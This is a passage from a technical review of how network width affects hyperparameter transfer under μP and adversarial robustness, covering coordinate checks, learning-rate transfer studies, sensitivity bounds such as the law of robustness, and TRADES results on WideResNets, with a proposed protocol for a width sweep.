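μP is easy to implement incorrectly, and Yang and colleagues recommend a test they call a coordinate check. For each width, the researcher records the typical size of the entries in every activation vector over the first few training steps, then plots it against width. A line that rises or falls steadily means that some layer has the wrong scaling. Yang and colleagues plotted how much the logits, attention scores and word embeddings in their own transformer changed from initialization over four steps of Adam. Under μP, these changes all stayed level as width increased.

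The logits are an exception at initialization. Under μP, their initial size shrinks as 1/√n, so narrow networks start with noisier outputs than wide ones. Initializing the output weights to zero removes this difference, and Yang and colleagues saw no loss of performance from doing so. They also recommend initializing the query weights to zero.

Comparing training losses across widths is another check that takes little compute. Under μP, with the same settings at every width, a wider network's loss should be no higher than a narrower one's throughout training. Yang and colleagues tested this on four-layer transformers from width 256 to 32,768, and it held except for a brief period that they attributed to noise, since they ran only one seed. If a wide network falls behind early in training, the implementation probably contains a mistake.

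The coordinate check also shows whether the entries of a token vector keep the same size as d_model grows, which determines whether relative and per-coordinate budgets agree. But a check over the first few steps can't establish this for the finished network. Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, tracked internal values in language models and found that these values, especially the attention scores, changed much more with the amount of training data than with model size. So it is worth measuring activation lengths again after training, before running any attack.

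The choice of activation function can also distort a comparison. Functions such as tanh flatten out for large inputs. The inputs to hidden units fluctuate more in a narrow network, so more of its units operate where the function is flat and gradients are small. Yang and colleagues recommend ReLU because this effect interferes with tuning narrow networks. The effect could also weaken a gradient-based attack by shrinking the input gradient, and a narrow network might then look more robust than it is.

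### Tuning a narrow network and training a wide one

If the best settings are the same at every width, a researcher can find them on a narrow network and copy them to a wide one. Yang and colleagues call this μTransfer and tested it on a translation model with 40 million parameters. With a fixed amount of computation, they could try five combinations of settings on the full model or 64 on a version a quarter as wide. Over 25 repeats of each search, the median translation score was 35.00 when they tuned the full model and 35.33 when they copied the settings from the narrow one. Copying settings under standard parametrization made training diverge.

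Their largest test transferred settings from width 256 to width 4,096, using a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters. Tuning took 7% as much compute as the final training run. The model reached a validation loss of 1.98, compared with 2.03 for a model trained with GPT-3's original settings. But the second model used a different kind of attention by mistake and ran at lower numerical precision, so the transferred settings may not explain the whole gain.

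Learning rates, their schedules, initial weight sizes and multipliers transferred across width in these experiments, above certain minimums such as a width of about 256 and 5,000 training steps. Dropout and weight decay, which mainly prevent overfitting, did not transfer well, because the right amount depends on the size of the dataset as well as the model. The experiments did not test the settings of adversarial training, such as ε and the weight λ on the attack term. Adversarial training can also act as a regularizer, so its strength may need separate adjustment as width grows.

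Yang and colleagues point out that the best learning rate stops changing at widths where the loss is still improving, and say that theory does not yet explain why. A learning rate can therefore transfer successfully between networks that still differ, and robust accuracy may keep changing well beyond the width at which the best learning rate stops changing.

### What stays the same across widths, and for how long

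Vyas and colleagues compared μP networks of different widths. They trained every width on the same data in the same order, and in their main experiments they avoided repeating examples. They tracked the score that each network gave to the correct class of a single held-out image. In sufficiently wide networks, this score changed in almost the same way during training. Across the whole test set, the distance between a network's scores and those of the widest network shrank steadily as width increased.

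They also compared the distribution of preactivations, which are the sums that hidden units compute before applying the nonlinearity. In the last block of an image classifier, the preactivations followed a bell curve at initialization but not after training. The distribution would hardly have changed in a lazy network, so this change is evidence that the networks learned features. The trained distribution was also nearly the same at every width, which is evidence that the features were similar.

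This agreement depends on the parametrization. Vyas and colleagues compared two series of convolutional networks that were identical at width 128, one using μP and the other using a parametrization that leads to the lazy regime. In the lazy series, wider networks trained more slowly because feature learning decreased with width. When transformers were trained on Wikipedia text with standard parametrization and the same learning rate at every width, the widest ones barely learned, and among the rest a wider model was not always closer to the widest one.

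On harder tasks, the gaps that opened between μP networks of different widths followed a power law. After two passes through ImageNet or one through the Wikipedia text, the training loss at width n fitted C·n^(−β) + D very closely. The exponent β depended on the task and was far from 1, the value that the standard theory of small finite-width corrections predicts. A universal 1/n correction therefore could not convert a narrow network's loss into a wide one's at that stage.

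Vyas and colleagues traced the gap between narrow and wide networks to two causes. The first is that networks of the same width give somewhat different outputs when they start from different random weights. The variance of those outputs falls as 1/n. Averaging the outputs of several networks removes this noise, and on ImageNet three networks gave most of the benefit. But an average of narrow networks still did worse than a single wide one. They call this remaining gap the bias of narrower width, and in narrow networks it was much larger than the effect of the variance. Running more seeds therefore makes a narrow network's result more precise but doesn't bring it closer to the wide network's.

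A simple model suggests where the bias comes from. A lazy network learns some components of the target function quickly and others slowly. Vyas and colleagues found that the range of learning speeds was nearly the same at every width, but that the slow components made up more of the target in narrow networks. They saw a similar pattern in their trained image classifiers.

Repeating the data caused further problems. On a set of 200,000 images, the loss on the training images did not converge as width increased, although the loss on test images did. On 50,000 images with half of the labels noisy, some averages of narrow networks beat averages of wider ones. Adversarial training on small image sets usually makes many passes over the same images, so differences between widths may be larger there than in the results without repetition.

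Vyas and colleagues did not run adversarial attacks on their networks. Their closest measure of sensitivity was the sharpness of the loss, which also behaved consistently across widths. However, sharpness describes how the loss curves when the weights change, rather than when the input changes.

### Where transfer of the learning rate fails

The early evidence that the best learning rate transfers across widths in transformers came from an unusual training setup, with a constant learning rate and many passes over a small text. Blake, Eichenberg and colleagues (2024), in *u-μP*, repeated this setup and also found that the best learning rate hardly changed with width. But when they used a standard setup for Llama, a family of language models, it drifted with width, even under μP. They think overfitting had made the earlier transfer look better than it was.

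Blake and colleagues removed the drift by taking the trainable parameters out of the normalization layers and making weight decay independent of the learning rate. In the usual version of the AdamW optimizer, each step shrinks the weights by a fraction equal to the learning rate times the decay setting. Since μP lowers the hidden layers' learning rate as 1/n, it also weakens their decay in wider models, and the independent version avoids this.

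"u-μP: The Unit-Scaled Maximal Update Parametrization" changes one of μP's rules. μP keeps the embedding layer's Adam learning rate constant as the width n grows, but a rate proportional to 1/√n worked better in the paper's tests. With that rule, a model of width 2,048 reached the same loss as a model of width 4,096 with the constant rate. The paper gives no theoretical reason for the new rule. The full method, u-μP, also gives all weights, activations and gradients a typical size of 1 at the start of training. With it, the best learning rate at width 256 was close to the best at width 4,096. The best rate changed more with depth than with training length or batch size.

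At about 7 billion parameters, u-μP and standard parametrization gave similar results. On HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning, the u-μP model scored 53.4% and the standard model scored 52.4%. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, they scored 29.0% and 29.6%, respectively. The standard model was a reasonable baseline because its learning rate was scaled inversely with width.

Zhou and colleagues make a stronger case against μTransfer. They used mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only part of the network, with standard parametrization and a single learning rate for all layers. They found the best learning rate for models of 550 million to 3 billion parameters and fitted a formula to the results. In this formula, the best rate is proportional to N^(−0.22)·D^(−0.35), where N is model size and D is the number of training tokens. At a fixed D, the formula gives a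 best rate for 12 billion parameters that is about half the best rate for 550 million.

They then trained models of 4 billion and 12 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens, once with the learning rate from the formula and once with settings transferred through μP. The formula gave better results on knowledge tests at both sizes. After a final stage of training on higher-quality data, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 43.5% on MMLU with the formula and 42.2% with μP. Tuning separate learning rates for different parts of the network brought almost no further gain.

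Zhou and colleagues attribute this partly to QK-Norm, a newer component that normalizes the queries and keys used to compute attention scores. With QK-Norm, the scores in their standard-parametrization models did not blow up as width increased. When they removed it, the scores grew as Yang and colleagues had described. A modern architecture can therefore prevent some of the imbalance that μP was designed to correct.

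μP could still suit a width sweep despite these results. Zhou and colleagues tested one type of architecture with one learning-rate schedule, and the models in their fit grew in width and depth together. They also judged the methods by final performance, whereas a sweep needs networks that differ only in width. Still, their results show that standard parametrization with a separately tuned learning rate at each width is a serious alternative. Training a few widths both ways would show whether a trend in sensitivity depends on the parametrization.

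### A perturbation size that does not transfer

Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) resembles adversarial training, but it perturbs the network's weights instead of its input. At each step, it moves the weights a distance r in the direction that raises the loss most, computes the gradient there, and uses that gradient to update the original weights. *μP²* (Haas, Xu and colleagues, 2024) studies how to set the radius r as networks get wider.

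SAM normally uses one radius for the whole network and divides it among the layers in proportion to the lengths of their gradients. Under μP, these lengths scale differently with the width n: roughly as √n for the last layer, 1 for a hidden layer and 1/√n for the first. At width 4,096 these factors are 64, 1 and 1/64, so the last layer gets almost the whole radius, a hidden layer about 1/64 of it and the first layer about 1/4,096.

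Haas and colleagues prove what this means in the limit of infinite width:

- If r stays constant or shrinks more slowly than 1/√n, the network's output blows up.
- If r shrinks faster than 1/√n, the perturbation vanishes in every layer, and SAM turns into ordinary SGD.
- If r shrinks exactly as 1/√n, the perturbation has a lasting effect in the last layer only.

No single radius can therefore effectively perturb every layer of a very wide network. The paper shows that this also holds under standard parametrization. Its solution, μP², scales the radius separately for each layer so that every layer's perturbation affects the output by an amount that does not depend on width.

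In a three-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 with a single perturbation radius scaled as 1/√n, the best combination of learning rate and radius changed as width increased, and SAM did not consistently improve on SGD. When the radius was scaled separately for each layer, the best combination stayed the same across widths and test accuracy improved. The best learning rate and radius also transferred together across widths in residual networks and vision transformers.

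Adversarial training on inputs has no radius to divide among layers, so this result does not carry over directly. It shows, however, that a perturbation size can fail to transfer across widths even when the learning rate transfers well. None of the μP experiments described here used adversarial training on inputs. A researcher who combines it with μP should tune the learning rate on attacked inputs at two or more widths to check whether the best value changes.

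The division of the radius also suggests a risk for attacks on internal activations. If an attacker perturbs several layers under one joint budget, each layer's share may change with width. Recording those shares would show whether the attack still tests the same part of the network as width changes.

### A protocol for a width sweep

The plan below is for a hypothetical sweep of eight-layer transformers. It uses μP with a base width of 256, where the tuned Adam learning rate for hidden layers is 0.004. The parameter counts exclude embeddings and the output layer.

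| d_model | Heads of size 64 | Hidden-layer Adam rate | Parameters | Seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 4 | 0.004 | 6.3 million | 24 |
| 512 | 8 | 0.002 | 25 million | 12 |
| 1,024 | 16 | 0.001 | 101 million | 6 |
| 2,048 | 32 | 0.0005 | 403 million | 3 |

Before the main runs, a coordinate check and a short learning-rate search at two widths should test whether the scaling works. If the best learning rate shifts with width, Blake and colleagues' changes to normalization and weight decay are worth trying. If it still shifts, the rate needs tuning at each width, and the results should state the rates used.

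Depth stays at eight layers throughout, partly because settings transfer less reliably across depth than across width.

As width changes, either the number of attention heads or their size has to change, because d_model usually equals the number of heads times the head size. Vyas and colleagues kept the number fixed and let the heads grow, whereas the GPT-3 family keeps the size fixed and adds heads. Yang and colleagues found that settings transfer either way, so choosing one rule and stating it matters more than which rule is chosen. Transfer is less reliable when heads are very small. When the narrowest of their translation models had heads of size 8, the best multiplier for the attention scores was noisy and did not match the best value in wider models. The values matched when heads were at least 128, and Yang and colleagues say that 32 is generally enough.

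A study should also state how it sets the amount of training data for each width. Training every width on the same tokens in the same order best isolates the effect of width. Giving larger models more data is closer to how developers train them, but the trend then reflects both width and training length. The results should also include the number of passes over the data.

The table uses fewer seeds as the width n grows because the variance of the outputs across seeds falls as 1/n. With 24 seeds at width 256 and 3 at width 2,048, the average output is about equally precise at both widths. The extra narrow runs add little compute, since all 24 together take roughly an eighth as much as the three widest. Robust accuracy may not follow this 1/n rule, so the results should include its measured spread across seeds.

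Clean accuracy should be the same at every width or reported next to each robustness result, since robust accuracy can rise with clean accuracy even if attacks succeed just as often. One way to match clean accuracy is to compare checkpoints saved when each network reached, say, 80%, although the wide network will usually have seen less data by then. Another is to attack only the examples that every network classifies correctly, which keeps the training equal but leaves out the harder examples.

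## What theory predicts for sensitivity as width grows

Theorems seem to disagree about how width affects sensitivity, with one bound growing with width, another shrinking, and a third rising and then falling. Much of the disagreement arises because the theorems differ in the scale of the output, which weights training changes, and which vector the attacker perturbs. A network small enough to work out by hand shows how much each difference matters.

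### A two-layer network worked by hand

Take a network with d inputs, n hidden units and one output:

f(x) = n^(−s) · Σ aᵢ φ(wᵢ·x)

The sum runs over the n units, and φ is ReLU. Each aᵢ is +1 or −1 at random, and each weight vector wᵢ has random entries with variance 1/d, so its length is about 1. The entries of x have typical size 1. The exponent s sets the scale of the output. Setting s = 1/2 matches common initialization and leads to the lazy regime, while s = 1 leads to feature learning.

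The input gradient is n^(−s) · Σ aᵢ φ′(wᵢ·x) wᵢ. For ReLU, φ′ is 1 for the units that are on, about half of them, and 0 for the rest, so the sum contains about n/2 vectors of length 1 with random signs. Their squared lengths add and the cross terms mostly cancel, so the sum has length about √(n/2).

| s | Gradient length before training | At n = 256 | At n = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | √(n/2) | 11.3 | 45.3 |
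| 1/2 | √(1/2) | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 1/√(2n) | 0.044 | 0.011 |

The scaling exponents are 1/2, 0 and −1/2, although the three networks differ only by a constant factor at each width.

Training adds a part to the gradient that does not cancel across units. Suppose it gives every unit's term a component of size c along one shared direction, the one that separates the classes. The n components add up to nc, which contributes n^(1−s)·c to the gradient. With s = 1, this contribution is c at every width. If c is 0.5, the full gradient's length is 0.502 at width 256 and 0.500 at width 4,096, even though the random part has fallen fourfold. A sweep over widths would therefore find that gradient length scales with an exponent of −1/2 in untrained networks and 0 in trained ones.

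With s = 1/2, the gradient would grow as √n if the shared component c stayed the same size. In lazy training, c shrinks as 1/√n because each unit's weights change less in a wider network. This keeps the learned part of the gradient constant as width grows. The random part also stays constant, so widening the network does not remove it.

This calculation doesn't determine the value of c, which depends on the data and the training method. If c changes with width, so does the sensitivity of the trained network, and scaling arguments alone cannot predict that change.

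Before training, each wᵢ·x has a typical size of 1, so the output, like the gradient length, is about n^(−s)·√(n/2). Dividing the output by the gradient length gives a first-order distance to the decision boundary of about 1 for any n and s. The input has length √d, so this distance is about 1/√d of the input's length, or 1.8% for a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels.

De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Random Deep Neural Networks*, prove that for deep random networks in the limit of infinite width, the distance from an input to the decision boundary scales as the length of the input divided by √d, in any ℓp norm, where d is the input dimension. Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, show that a step along the input gradient finds an adversarial example with high probability. Earlier proofs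 required the width to be less than exponential in d, but theirs puts no such limit on the width. So random networks are vulnerable at every width, and the input dimension determines how large a perturbation is needed.

### Perturbing the hidden layer instead

Now suppose the attacker adds δ to the hidden vector h, whose n entries have a typical size of 1. The output is v·h, where v holds the readout weights. A random readout has weights of ±1/√n, so its n terms mostly cancel and leave an output of about 1. A learned readout has weights of size 1/n whose signs match those of h, so its n terms add up to about 1. Because the two networks have outputs of the same size, their sensitivities can be compared directly.

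The largest change in the output is the budget times the dual norm of v:

| Budget for δ | Random readout, weights ±1/√n | Learned readout, weights ±1/n |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed Euclidean length ε | ε: level | ε/√n: falls |
| Fixed max norm ε | ε√n: grows | ε: level |
| Relative, length ρ√n | ρ√n: grows | ρ: level |

With a relative budget of 10%, an attack can change the random readout's output by 1.6 at width 256 and by 6.4 at width 4,096. It changes the learned readout's output by 0.1 at both widths. The random readout is fragile because its output depends on cancellation between terms. The attacker shifts each entry according to the sign of its weight, so the resulting changes add up instead of cancelling.

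A trained readout may combine learned weights of size 1/n with a random remainder. If the remainder has size 0.01/√n, the same attack changes the output by 0.101 at width 256, 0.119 at 4,096 and 0.275 at 65,536. A sweep from 256 to 4,096 would give an exponent of about 0.06, but the exponent from 4,096 to 65,536 is 0.30.

For comparison, a relative attack on the input of the random network with s = 1/2 changes the output by about ρ√(d/2), which does not depend on n. In both cases, the change in output grows as the square root of the number of coordinates the attacker controls, which for a hidden layer is the width.

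### A ceiling that rises with width

Wu and colleagues prove that the input gradient of a fully connected ReLU network of width n and depth H is O(√(nH)), meaning at most of order √(nH), up to a constant factor. Because this is only an upper bound, it does not prove their conclusion that the network's local Lipschitz constant grows as the square root of width. A network whose gradient had length 1 at every width would also satisfy the bound. Their experiments do show growth in adversarially trained networks.

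The upper bound relies on lemmas from Gao, Cai and colleagues (2019), *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks*. In their network, the readout weights have variance 1 and all other weights have variance 2/n, which keeps the length of the hidden vector near 1 when the input has length 1. The proof bounds the gradient by the product of two norms. The readout vector has length O(√n), and the layers below it can stretch a vector by at most O(√H), so the √n in the bound comes entirely from the readout.

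This is the s = 1/2 network in other units, with hidden entries of size 1/√n and readout weights of size 1 instead of the other way round. √n is correct for an attack on the hidden vector, where it matches the entry for a random readout under a relative budget, but it is too high for an attack on the input. The product of norms equals the gradient length only if the readout points exactly along the direction that the lower layers stretch most, and a random readout almost never does. Backpropagating through the random weights gives an input gradient of length about √d before training, up to a constant, at every width. With 3,072 inputs and a width of 307,200, √d is 55 and √n is 554.

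Giving the readout weights a variance of 1/n would remove √n from the bound. It would also shrink the output by a factor of √n, so the decision boundary would not move.

Sensitivity could still actually grow with width during training. Gao and colleagues keep training lazy by restricting each weight matrix to within R/√n of its starting point, where R is a constant. Even so, their lemmas allow the gradient at a fixed input to change by up to about n^(1/3), ignoring logarithmic and depth factors. This is also an upper bound, so the actual change may be smaller.

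The theorem covers only extremely small perturbations. For an input of length 1 and a network with H layers of width n, it requires R/√n + ε to be less than c/(H⁶(log n)³), where c is a small constant. For ten layers of width 1,000, ε must be below c divided by about 330 million.

Gao and colleagues developed these lemmas to prove that, if a network is wide enough, adversarial training brings its loss on attacked training examples close to the best that any network near the starting point can achieve. They also prove that very wide networks near the starting point can have almost no loss on these examples. But the required width is enormous. In the convergence theorem, it grows as the sixteenth power of depth, so doubling the depth multiplies it by 65,536. The guarantee applies only to training examples and to the attack used in training, and Gao and colleagues leave robustness on new examples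 as an open question.

### Average sensitivity and the role of initialization

For the same initialization in the lazy regime, Zhu and colleagues derive a bound that tends to a constant as width grows. They measure the average change in output under random perturbations. For a network with one output, this is roughly the gradient length times ε/√d, so at fixed d it changes with width in the same way as the gradient length. The limit of their bound agrees with the √d estimate above. They also converted the earlier bound of Wu and colleagues to this measure, and it still grew as √n.

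At moderate widths, the bound is not constant. With He initialization, which gives each weight a variance of 2 divided by the number of inputs to its layer, the average change per unit of ε is at most of order

√(H³n/d) · e^(−n/H³) + √(o/d)

where H is the depth and o is the number of outputs. The first term grows as √n at small widths, peaks at n = H³/2 and then vanishes. For four layers, 784 pixels and ten classes, the expression equals 1.00 at width 16, 1.09 at width 32, 0.20 at width 256 and 0.11 at width 1,024. With ten layers, the first term peaks at width 500, so a sweep from 64 to 512 would cover only the rising part.

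An upper bound cannot show whether the true sensitivity peaks, or where. Zhu and colleagues therefore trained fully connected networks on the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits, at widths from 16 to 16,384 and depths from 2 to 10. At every depth, the measured average rose with width and then fell.

The bound increases with depth under He initialization but decreases under LeCun initialization. LeCun initialization gives every weight half the variance that He initialization does, so the bound contains an extra factor of (1/√2)^(H−2), where H is the number of layers. For ten layers, this factor is 1/16. Zhu and colleagues conclude that depth helps robustness under LeCun initialization.

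Before training, this benefit comes only from the scale of the outputs. In a ReLU network without biases, switching from He's rule to LeCun's with the same random draws only rescales the scores, so the decision boundary does not move. LeCun initialization could still affect robustness by changing what the network learns, but the factor of 1/16 is not evidence that it does.

Zhu and colleagues also study two-layer networks outside the lazy regime, with initial weights that shrink at least as fast as n^(−3/2). Their bound for these networks falls steadily with width, and falls faster when the initial weights are smaller. In their experiments, the measured sensitivity also fell with width and was well below that of lazy networks. But the proof covers only an early stage of training, when the output may still be close to zero. The gradient is then small for the same reason, so it would be fairer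 to compare the smallest successful perturbations.

Normalization adds a depth effect that greater width does not remove. In Soleymani and Daneshmand's worst case, the Lipschitz constant of a network with normalization grows exponentially with depth, regardless of width. The much milder √H in Wu and colleagues' bound applies to networks without normalization.

### The law of robustness

A lower bound can rule out smooth networks, which a ceiling cannot do. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, prove one for models that fit noisy data. Suppose a model has p parameters and its training set has N examples with d inputs each. The noise is the part of the labels that the inputs do not determine. If the model's mean squared error on the training set is clearly below the noise level, its Lipschitz constant is, with high probability, at least of order

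√(Nd/p)

This leaves out logarithmic factors and a factor that depends on the noise and on how far the error is below that noise. The constant is for Euclidean perturbations, with the data scaled so that inputs have length about 1 and labels lie between −1 and 1.

The proof relies on isoperimetry, a property of many high-dimensional distributions. It means that a function with a small Lipschitz constant takes nearly the same value on almost all inputs. The argument then runs as follows, for labels that are randomly +1 or −1:

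1. Take one function with Lipschitz constant L. Since its values cluster around a single number, it can't be near +1 on many inputs and near −1 on many others. The probability that it fits all N labels is at most about e^(−Nd/L²).
2. A model with p parameters can represent about e^p noticeably different functions, ignoring logarithms.
3. The probability that any of them fits is therefore at most about e^(p − Nd/L²). This is tiny unless L is at least about √(Nd/p).

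CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 input values each, so Nd is about 154 million. For a network with 10 million parameters, the bound is √15.4, or about 3.9, up to constants. It falls to 1 when the network has about 154 million parameters.

At fixed depth, p grows roughly as the square of the width n, so the bound falls roughly as 1/n. For the earlier fully connected network with six weight matrices, the bound is 12.1 at width 256, 4.6 at width 1,024 and 1.4 at width 4,096.

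Under the law, a smooth fit requires a large network. Bubeck and Sellke construct such a fit by placing a smooth bump on each training example, which takes N(d + 1) parameters and gives a Lipschitz constant of order one. But the law does not guarantee that training will find a smooth fit, and gradient descent on a network of that size may produce a much steeper function.

The law also concerns the steepest slope anywhere in the input space. Bubeck and Sellke point out that a function can fit the data while its average squared gradient is exponentially small, so gradients measured on test images cannot confirm or refute the law. The law is also compatible with the upper bound of Wu and colleagues, because that bound applies to the slope near a given input. As width grows, slopes near the data could rise, fall or stay the same without violating either theorem.

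The value of 3.9 is also too small to explain the vulnerability of real networks. If the hidden constants were 1, a network that met the bound exactly would need a perturbation of at least 26% of the input's length to change its output by 1. Attacks on ordinary classifiers succeed with far smaller perturbations, so under the law, networks of that size could be much smoother than training usually makes them.

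The bound for deep networks, √(Nd/(Hp)), also has depth in the denominator, which seems to favour adding layers over widening them. Bubeck and Sellke are cautious about this reading because the dependence on depth almost disappears if the product of the layers' operator norms grows no faster than a power of the network's size. They also rule out getting around the law by training a large network and then teaching a small one to imitate it, since the small network's bound improves by at most a logarithmic factor in the size of the large one.

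Gao and colleagues had found a related requirement with a counting argument based on the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a class of models can label in every possible way. A class that can robustly fit any labels on N well-separated examples must have a VC dimension of at least order Nd, whereas ordinary fitting is possible with about N parameters.

### How much depends on the data distribution

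Isoperimetry holds for Gaussian vectors and for points spread evenly over a sphere, but real images may not satisfy it. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2023) derives a bound without assuming it. For any distribution of inputs within a bounded region, and in any ℓp norm, the Lipschitz constant must be at least of order √(N/p). This bound lacks the √d factor of the isoperimetric bound, so a smooth fit might need only about N parameters instead of Nd.

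Bubeck and Sellke discuss two intermediate cases. In the first, images probably occupy a much smaller set than their pixel count suggests, so the law may hold with an effective dimension in place of d. They cite an estimate of about 40 for ImageNet's effective dimension. In the second case, the inputs satisfy only a weaker condition called a Poincaré inequality, and the bound becomes N√d/p. The table applies each version to 50,000 images and 10 million parameters, leaving out constants.

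| Assumption about the inputs | Lower bound | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Isoperimetry in all 3,072 dimensions | √(Nd/p) | 3.9 |
| Isoperimetry with an effective dimension of 40 | √(40N/p) | 0.45 |
| Poincaré inequality only | N√d/p | 0.28 |
| Any bounded distribution | √(N/p) | 0.07 |

Only the first value is a real constraint, because two random directions on a sphere of radius 1 are about 1.4 apart, and a function that equals 1 at one and −1 at the other already has a Lipschitz constant of at least about 1.4. For this network, the law matters only if the effective dimension is in the hundreds or more.

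Bubeck and Sellke's theorem also allows mixtures of isoperimetric distributions, which could represent separate classes. With CIFAR-10's 50,000 training examples, however, its formal conditions exclude even a mixture of two components, so the theorem as stated does not cover the dataset's ten classes. The scaling may still hold well outside these conditions, because the constants in such conditions usually reflect how the proof works.

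"A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry" compares its law with Mądry and colleagues' experiments on MNIST, but calls the comparison highly speculative. In those experiments, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at around 3 million. For 60,000 images with an effective dimension between 15 and 150, the law requires roughly 1 to 10 million parameters. This is closer to the experimental results than the old rule of one parameter per example, but the tenfold range for the dimension makes the test weak. The paper uses similar reasoning to suggest that robust ImageNet models need at least 10 to 100 billion parameters.

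Wu, Huang and Zhang also prove that any function that fits the data below the noise level has a Lipschitz constant of at least order N^(1/d), where N is the number of examples and d is the input dimension. This holds however many parameters the function has, so widening a network cannot avoid the bound. With 50,000 examples, N^(1/d) is 224 for two inputs but only 1.004 for 3,072 inputs, so the bound has no practical effect on images. It becomes important only when the number of examples is more than exponential in the input dimension.

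### Whether training finds a smooth solution

The effect of width on sensitivity can depend on which weights are trained. *Beyond the Universal Law of Robustness* (Bombari, Kiyani and Mondelli, 2023) compares two simplified models that both fit the training data exactly. In the random-features model, the hidden weights stay at their random starting values and only the readout is trained. In the tangent-kernel model, the hidden weights of a two-layer network are trained, but the network's output is approximated as a linear function of those weights around their starting values, as in the lazy regime. Sensitivity is defined as the length of a test input times the length of the output's gradient with respect to that input. This is approximately the largest change in output per unit of perturbation size, where perturbation size is measured as a fraction of the input's length.

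For random features, sensitivity is provably at least of order N^(1/6), where N is the number of training examples, however wide the model is. N^(1/6) is about 6 for 50,000 examples, and it doubles when the number of examples grows 64-fold. A model can therefore meet the law's size requirement, with far more than Nd parameters, and still be sensitive.

The proof starts from the noise in the labels. A model that fits the noise must respond to small differences between inputs, so its sensitivity is at least proportional to the noise. The rest of the proof estimates how strongly the gradient at a new input depends on the training examples. This part requires the average slope of the activation function under a standard Gaussian to be nonzero, as it is for tanh. The theorem also assumes that N(log N)³ is well below d^(3/2), so it is doubtful that it applies to CIFAR-10, where N(log N)³ is about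 63 million and d^(3/2) is about 170,000.

The tangent-kernel model can be much less sensitive. With an even activation function, such as x², its sensitivity is at most of order log n · √(Nd/p), which matches the law of robustness apart from the logarithm. Since p is proportional to nd here, the bound falls roughly as 1/√n, so quadrupling the width roughly halves it. Training can therefore find a solution about as smooth as the law allows. However, this form of the result requires N to be at most of order n, and n at most of order d. That means there can be no more training examples than input dimensions, up to a constant factor, and CIFAR-10 has 16 times as many.

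The activation function made a large difference in experiments too. Bombari and colleagues increased the number of parameters on synthetic data and on pairs of classes from MNIST and CIFAR-10. On the synthetic data, sensitivity kept falling with x² but levelled off with tanh, in both kinds of model. In the tangent-kernel model, it levelled off at about ten times the values for x². The difference was still visible on the real images. So even in the lazy regime, whether a wider network is less sensitive depends on its activation function.

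The law of robustness and the lower bound for random features both apply to models that fit noise. Bubeck and Sellke note that a network could avoid the law if its training stopped once the error reached the noise level. *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks* (2026) reports that, for infinitely wide networks in the lazy regime, early stopping can give a robust network, while fitting noisy labels exactly gives a vulnerable one. Width is the same in both cases, so the difference comes from how long training lasts. If wide networks in a sweep fit their training labels exactly and narrow ones do not, a rise in sensitivity may come from fitting the noise. Recording the training error at each width would show whether the networks differ in this way.

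## Carrying adversarial-training results from narrow to wide image classifiers

Most of the evidence on width and adversarial training comes from image classifiers. The same budget suits every width, so the main difficulty is choosing the training settings for the wide network.

### The evidence that capacity helps

In 2017, Mądry and colleagues tested the effect of capacity by widening networks without adding layers. For handwritten digits, they started with a convolutional network that had layers of 2 and 4 channels and a hidden layer of 64 units, then repeatedly doubled all three sizes. The attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. For CIFAR-10, they compared a residual network with a version ten times as wide, and the attacker could change each color value by up to 8/255 on the same scale.

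The smallest digit-classification networks could learn to classify clean images, but after adversarial training with PGD they gave every image the same label. As the networks got wider, the loss on attacked training images fell. Mądry and colleagues explain that a robust decision boundary must keep the whole box of perturbed images around each original on the correct side, which takes a more complicated shape than separating the originals alone. Among networks trained only on clean images, wider ones also resisted one-step attacks better.

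The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 87.3% of clean images and 45.8% of images attacked with 20 steps of PGD. These experiments show that a network can be too narrow for adversarial training to work at all. But they tested only two widths on CIFAR-10, so they don't show how far the benefit of extra width continues, or whether both widths should be trained with the same settings.

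### The same penalty at three widths

Wu and colleagues studied both questions with WideResNet-34, a 34-layer residual network whose channel counts grow with a width factor. Its three stages have 16, 32 and 64 channels at factor 1, and 160, 320 and 640 at factor 10. They trained networks with factors of 1, 5 and 10 on CIFAR-10, using TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2019. TRADES adds a penalty, weighted by λ, for how much an attack changes the network's predicted probabilities, rather than for how much it raises the loss. Raising λ makes predictions more stable but lowers natural accuracy.

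The perturbation budget was 8/255, the test attack was 20-step PGD, and each result is an average of three runs. The table shows results for λ = 6, the value used in the original TRADES paper. The last column can be calculated from natural and robust accuracy.

| Width factor | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy | Perturbation stability | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.26% | 47.81% | 69.33% | 37.3% |
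| 5 | 84.44% | 54.45% | 68.27% | 35.5% |
| 10 | 84.90% | 54.18% | 67.25% | 36.2% |

Stability falls as width grows, and Wu and colleagues conclude that wider networks are more vulnerable to perturbations. In their view, higher natural accuracy makes up for the lost stability when width increases from 1 to 5, but not from 5 to 10. They connect the loss of stability to their √(nH) bound on the input gradient.

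However, the rise in natural accuracy can explain the whole fall in stability. At factor 1, the attack changed 37.3% of the correct predictions but only about 9% of the wrong ones. This is expected, because the attack pushes predictions away from the true label, and a wrong prediction already differs from it. A network that corrects some of its mistakes therefore loses stability even if neither rate changes. If both rates had stayed at their factor-1 values, the rise in natural accuracy to 84.90% would have lowered stability to 66.9%. Measured stability at factor 10 was slightly higher, at 67.25%.

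With Mądry's version of adversarial training (λ = 1), this explanation accounts for only about a third of the fall in stability. Stability fell from 66.48% at factor 1 to 61.62% at factor 10, while the same calculation predicts 64.9%. The attack success rate also rose from 37.9% to 41.5%, so correct predictions became easier to change in the wider network. Whether this happens depends on the training method.

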